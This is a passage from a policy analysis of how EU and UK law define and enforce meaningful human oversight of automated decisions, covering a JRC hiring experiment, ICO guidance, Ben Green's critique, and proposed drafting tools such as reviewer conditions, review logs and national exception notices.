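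Researchers could measure both risks by testing recruiters in several countries with the same wrong scores under normal working conditions. If recruiters missed most of the errors in every country, the weakness would be shared. If they caught most of them in one country and hardly any in another, national practice would matter a great deal, and it would be worth finding out what the better country did.

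## How drafters could reduce divergence

A common rule helps only if it improves the reviews people get, so drafters need to know what enables a reviewer to catch a bad decision. The experimental evidence on this is limited and fairly discouraging.

### How professionals respond to automated advice

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who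 had done well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used the fair model showed no preference for women, but the model did not reduce bias by nationality.

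Even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, though most would have earned more by always following either model. The models' influence was weak, but apparently strong enough to reverse an initially weak gender preference.

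These professionals had much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires. They were free to reject the advice, and they could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers had even warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A rule that lets reviewers override the advice and warns them about bias may therefore achieve little.

The experiment has limits. Only a few euros were at stake, and the professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance rather than on fair treatment. The professionals also had only the same information as the model, so they had no independent facts to correct it with. A recruiter who could phone a former employer might do better.

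In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for feedback on past decisions and clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

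The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed their managers made the decisions, but managers often studied the high-scoring candidates and barely looked at the rest. In the ICO's case study, a manager reads the applications the software marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager reviews the green applications properly.

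Surveys of employers would miss this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies, because lawmakers assume people can, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by making it appear that an official will catch the mistakes.

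The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has cited human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated detection of benefit fraud. It estimates that its algorithms for detecting fraud in one major benefit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Potential savings of this size give the department a strong incentive to believe that its reviewers are effective.

Green doubts that requiring "meaningful" oversight would solve the problem, because reviewers often override good advice, and explanations can make them trust bad advice. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

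One reply is that human oversight has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, also connects it with accountability and empathy. A woman who has lost her housing benefit may want someone to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This argument supports a proper review on request, but it does little to justify having an official confirm hundreds of refusals a day without ever meeting a claimant.

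Passenger screening is a partial counterexample to Green's claim about reviewers' ability. Human reviewers of passenger matches rejected most of them, perhaps because they could check facts such as a passenger's identity. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had nothing comparable to check. The success of human review may depend heavily on the reviewer having evidence the software lacked, and drafters can require that reviewers have such evidence.

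Green's alternative would also need capable institutions, and many of Europe's regulators are short of staff. But a modest version would fit the AI Act. Article 27 already requires public bodies to describe their planned oversight before they use a high-risk system, and legislators could require them to test it too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) contains a worksheet that could help. Its hiring example, about software that scores recorded interviews, lists unfair discrimination as the risk and later job performance as one outcome to assess. An employer that completed the worksheet would at least know what its reviewers were supposed to catch.

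### Defining real human involvement

No EU law specifies how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a definition to the UK version of the GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The provision has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

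This definition rules out the literal reading, under which any click by an official is enough. But the same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. An official who confirms a refusal after eight seconds has had that opportunity, so a precise definition can protect people less than a vague one.

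The evidence that the UK definition changes behaviour is weak so far. The ICO considers that the definition clarifies what its guidance already required, and employers had misjudged their own practice under that guidance. In March 2026 the regulator published more detailed draft guidance for consultation, which closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) lists the draft's main conditions: the person must get involved at the right time, have the power to change the decision, and have suitable training and the relevant data. These conditions would help a benefits office more than the word "meaningful" does.

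The definition was also part of a wider reform that loosened the rules. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Most organisations may now automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them obtain human intervention, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. EU drafters could adopt the definition without the rest of the reform.

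Drafters should be careful about copying rules that let a minister decide, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful human involvement. This power would let the law keep up with new technology, but a government short of caseworkers could use it to declare that quickly confirming a system's output is enough.

### Listing the reviewer's powers, time and information

A list of minimum conditions would address both copy-out and the freedom that organisations have to choose their own staffing. The Platform Work Directive already does part of this for the staff who oversee platforms' systems. A fuller list could require that the reviewer:

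- can change the outcome without a manager's permission
- sees the underlying documents and anything the affected person has submitted
- knows which kinds of error the software tends to make
- has enough time to read the file

The second item probably has the strongest case, because a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with its output. Interview participants wanted to know when they should override the software, which supports the third item.

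The evidence on how much time reviewers need is indirect. Green, quoted in Hindi (2025), notes that reviewers often have a tight schedule and many cases. The ICO likewise worried that managers would rely too much on scores when they had many applications. But the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not vary the time available, so it cannot show how many minutes drafters should require.

Staff time is also the main expense. An office that confirms 2,000 refusals spends about four and a half hours on them at eight seconds each, but would spend about 167 hours at five minutes each. A fixed minimum would waste time on simple cases, and staff could meet it by leaving a file open while they did something else. A better rule would require each organisation to set a time based on a trial with its own files, and to give the regulator the time and the trial results.

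### Requiring records of what reviewers do

Regulators and courts cannot tell nominal review from real review without records. If logs recorded when a reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and whether they changed the outcome, a claimant's lawyer could request them. The logs would also help the Commission show that bad practice was consistent and general.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted regular monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

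An override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the invented example below, two offices have the same rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the software recommends | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Recommendations officials override | 20, all correctly | 20, all correctly |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
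| Wrong refusals that go out | 0 | 180 |

A regulator would learn more by adding test files with known errors and counting how many the officials caught. This works well for errors of fact, such as an old address, but less well for fairness, where people may disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers who protect fundamental rights cannot just apply the provider's statistical measure of fairness, because EU discrimination law depends heavily on context. That makes it much harder to establish whether the software unduly influenced a particular reviewer.

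Records also let managers monitor their staff closely. The law could limit this by allowing the regulator to see individual results but giving managers only team averages.

### Making states justify their exceptions

Article 14(5) of the AI Act lets member states use national law to drop the two-person check on biometric matches for police and border authorities, without telling the Commission. A better clause would require the state to explain why the check is disproportionate for a particular use, notify the Commission of the exception, and renew it after, for example, three years. Notification would also address relocation, because the Commission could publish all the exceptions in one place, so nobody would have to search 27 sets of police laws.

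EU law already requires states to notify the Commission of draft national rules on products and online services. They must then normally wait three months before adopting them, while the Commission and other states comment. *Transposition of EU legislation into national law* (2026), the European Commission's manual for national authorities, describes this procedure and the Commission's plans for future laws. For some fields, the Commission is considering advance notification of draft national laws, with a binding assessment of whether they comply with EU law. It also wants exceptions from full harmonisation to have a solid justification.

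The drawbacks are delay and some loss of secrecy. An interior ministry might reasonably object to publishing which border crossing uses a single reviewer, but it could publish the legal exception without the location. There is less evidence for expiry dates than for notification. A busy parliament might renew every exception without discussion, though it would at least have to vote on each one.

### Showing where each element went

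A correlation table lists each provision of a directive next to the national provision that transposes it. It should show when a member state has omitted a right or moved it to another law, since a missing right leaves an empty row and a right that is supposed to be in another law needs a reference to that law.

States must already identify the national provisions that transpose each provision of a directive, as the Court of Justice held in its 2019 judgment about Belgium's high-speed networks. The European Commission encourages states to use its template for this, and warns that it may treat insufficient information as a failure to notify, which can lead to financial penalties. If a statute leaves the details to a minister or agency, the government must also show what they have done. A decree like Italy's, which relies on secondary legislation that nobody has adopted, should not meet this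 requirement.

The main weakness is that EUR-Lex, the EU's public law database, publishes the national statutes but not the tables that governments write to explain them. If it published the tables, a digital rights group like Homo Digitalis could check a government's claims within days. Governments might word their tables more cautiously, but they would still have to cite an article for each right.

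A table can also hide copy-out, because a row that repeats the directive's own words looks complete. The manual partly addresses this by allowing a state to transpose a provision by mere reference to the directive only if the provision contains no vague notion that needs further precision. This rule could easily extend to copying a vague phrase word for word, since copying makes the phrase no more precise. For the legal basis of police processing, EDRi calls for harmonised minimum standards for how specific national laws must be, and for infringement procedures against states that merely repeat the directive, in its own recommendations published with the study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues.

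A short table of how each state has used the AI Act's opening clauses would be useful, but tables would help little with the core of the Act, because states do not transpose it.

### Letting the Commission fill in the details

The Commission can adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. A committee of national representatives is usually involved. The act could specify what a reviewer must see before confirming a benefit refusal. It would apply in every member state and be easier to update than the law itself.

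Legislators would first have to give the Commission this power, and they refused it a similar one in the GDPR. The Commission has since promised to propose such powers only where strictly necessary. There is also a democratic objection, because whether a tired official's click counts as a human decision is a political question as well as a technical one.

The AI Act's common specifications are a narrower option, because they would not cover the deployer's staffing.

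### Peer review between authorities

Market surveillance authorities could compare their judgements before they reach conflicting decisions. Suppose the Irish and Lithuanian authorities each assess the same 100 anonymised case records from a benefits office. If the Irish authority judges the human review to be nominal in 40 cases and the Lithuanian authority in 10, they can go through the 30 or more cases on which they disagree and write down why.

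This would address differences in enforcement that no wording can remove. It would cost less than litigation and could begin before the first formal dispute. The Commission already uses expert groups and joint projects to help national authorities support one another with EU law. Its manual also recommends a Swedish practice in which officials who negotiated an EU law write down the reasons for its wording for the colleagues who will implement it. A similar note on "effectively overseen" could save several authorities from having to guess what the phrase was meant to require.

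There is little direct evidence that such exercises make decisions on human oversight more alike. The authorities with the fewest staff would find it hardest to take part, although they might benefit most. EDRi wants a stronger measure for the police, with the EDPB coordinating enforcement across countries. That would produce actual decisions, but it would need more staff and the cooperation of the police.

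### One clause redrafted

Article 11 of the LED requires a law that authorises automated police decisions to provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller". Drafters could make this wording more exact.

> *Illustration:* Any law that authorises solely automated decisions shall name the authority that must reconsider them on request. Within 14 days of a request, a member of that authority's staff who took no part in the decision shall examine the underlying evidence and the person's submissions, and may replace the decision. The authority shall give the person written reasons and keep a record of what the reviewer examined.

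The redraft contains seven elements that anyone can look for in a national law: a named authority, a deadline, a new reviewer, a duty to examine the evidence and submissions, a power to replace the decision, written reasons and a record.

If the directive had listed the required safeguards as seven concrete elements, the omission in Greece's 2019 police data law would have been clearer. Article 52 of that law provided no safeguards, so a correlation table would have had seven empty rows. The Greek data protection authority noticed the problem within months even under the existing wording, so the main benefit would have come later, in court. With all seven elements absent, the Commission could have argued more convincingly that a transposition measure was missing rather than incorrect, and asked for a financial penalty in the first case.

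The redraft would also catch a state that granted "human intervention" and nothing more.

The redraft would not have exposed the lack of fines and reprimands in Poland's police data law. Poland could have transposed all seven elements and still left its authority unable to punish a police force that ignored them. The redraft also would not help someone whom the police stop after an officer has glanced at a face match, because it still covers only decisions that are solely automated. To cover that case, drafters would have to replace "solely automated" with wording such as the Platform Work Directive's "taken or supported".

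### Weighing the objections

Detailed rules go out of date. A clause that requires a reviewer to open the file may mean little in 2030 if another AI system has already summarised it. Detail can also encourage box-ticking, since an office can document seven steps without anyone thinking about the case. These are good reasons to specify results and powers that outsiders can check, and to leave screen layouts and minutes to guidance. They are weaker reasons to keep "human intervention" undefined, because an undefined requirement is even easier to meet by box-ticking. Research on customised directives also suggests that more concrete national rules tend to work better in practice, while extra rules can make things worse.

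The objection to override quotas is stronger. If an office had to reverse 5% of refusals, officials would look for 50 to reverse in every 1,000, however many were wrong. In Office A, where 20 were wrong, they would also reverse 30 correct refusals. In Office B, where 200 were wrong, they could stop after 50 and leave 150 wrong refusals in place. The law should therefore not set a target, though an unusually low override rate should prompt an inspection.

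Uniform rules could reduce protection in countries that already have stronger safeguards. For example, a common EU rule that required less than Finland's non-automated review could put pressure on Finland to weaken that requirement. The risk has grown because the Commission now prefers exhaustive regulations for single market issues, partly to prevent states from adding requirements. Drafters can avoid most of this risk by setting a minimum standard for how organisations review decisions and harmonising only the design of the software. Companies would still face some national differences, but a bank can train its staff differently in two countries far more easily than it can maintain two versions of its software.

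The hardest objection to precise wording is that governments that disagree about what a reviewer must do may still agree on "human intervention", and a vague right may be better than none. The 1995 Directive would perhaps have had no rule on automated decisions if every government had had to accept a detailed one. But vague wording postpones the argument, often until someone without a lawyer has received a bad decision. A reasonable compromise would be to adopt the vague phrase with a date by which the Commission must define it, and a simple default that applies if the Commission is late. The default matters because this kind of work can run late, as the AI Act's standards have.

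### What could change without new legislation

Much of this could begin under existing law, though usually in a weaker form.

| Tool | What could happen now | What would need EU legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of human involvement | The EDPB could publish detailed guidelines | A binding definition in Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Reviewer's powers, time and information | Commission guidelines could explain "necessary support" in Article 26 of the AI Act; states could set rules for their own authorities | Binding minimum conditions for all deployers |
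| Records | The oversight standard could require software to log reviews and overrides | A duty on deployers to keep and report these figures |
| National exceptions | States could explain, publish and time-limit their own | A duty to do so under Article 14(5) of the AI Act |
| Correlation tables | Governments could publish the tables they already prepare | A general duty to publish them |
| Common rules from the Commission | Common specifications for Article 14, if the standard fails | A power to specify the deployer's duties |
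| Peer review | The European AI Board and the EDPB could organise exercises | Binding outcomes under the AI Act |

The Commission's planned guidelines on high-risk systems are probably the best place to start because, unlike the standard, they can cover the deployer's staff. They would not bind the courts, but a benefits office that gave its officials eight seconds per file would find it harder to claim that it did not know what "support" meant. To be useful, the guidelines need to appear well before December 2027, while offices are still buying software and planning staff numbers.

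The digital omnibus is the nearest opportunity for a binding change. Members of Parliament could still propose a definition of human involvement for Article 22, though they would have to persuade the member states.
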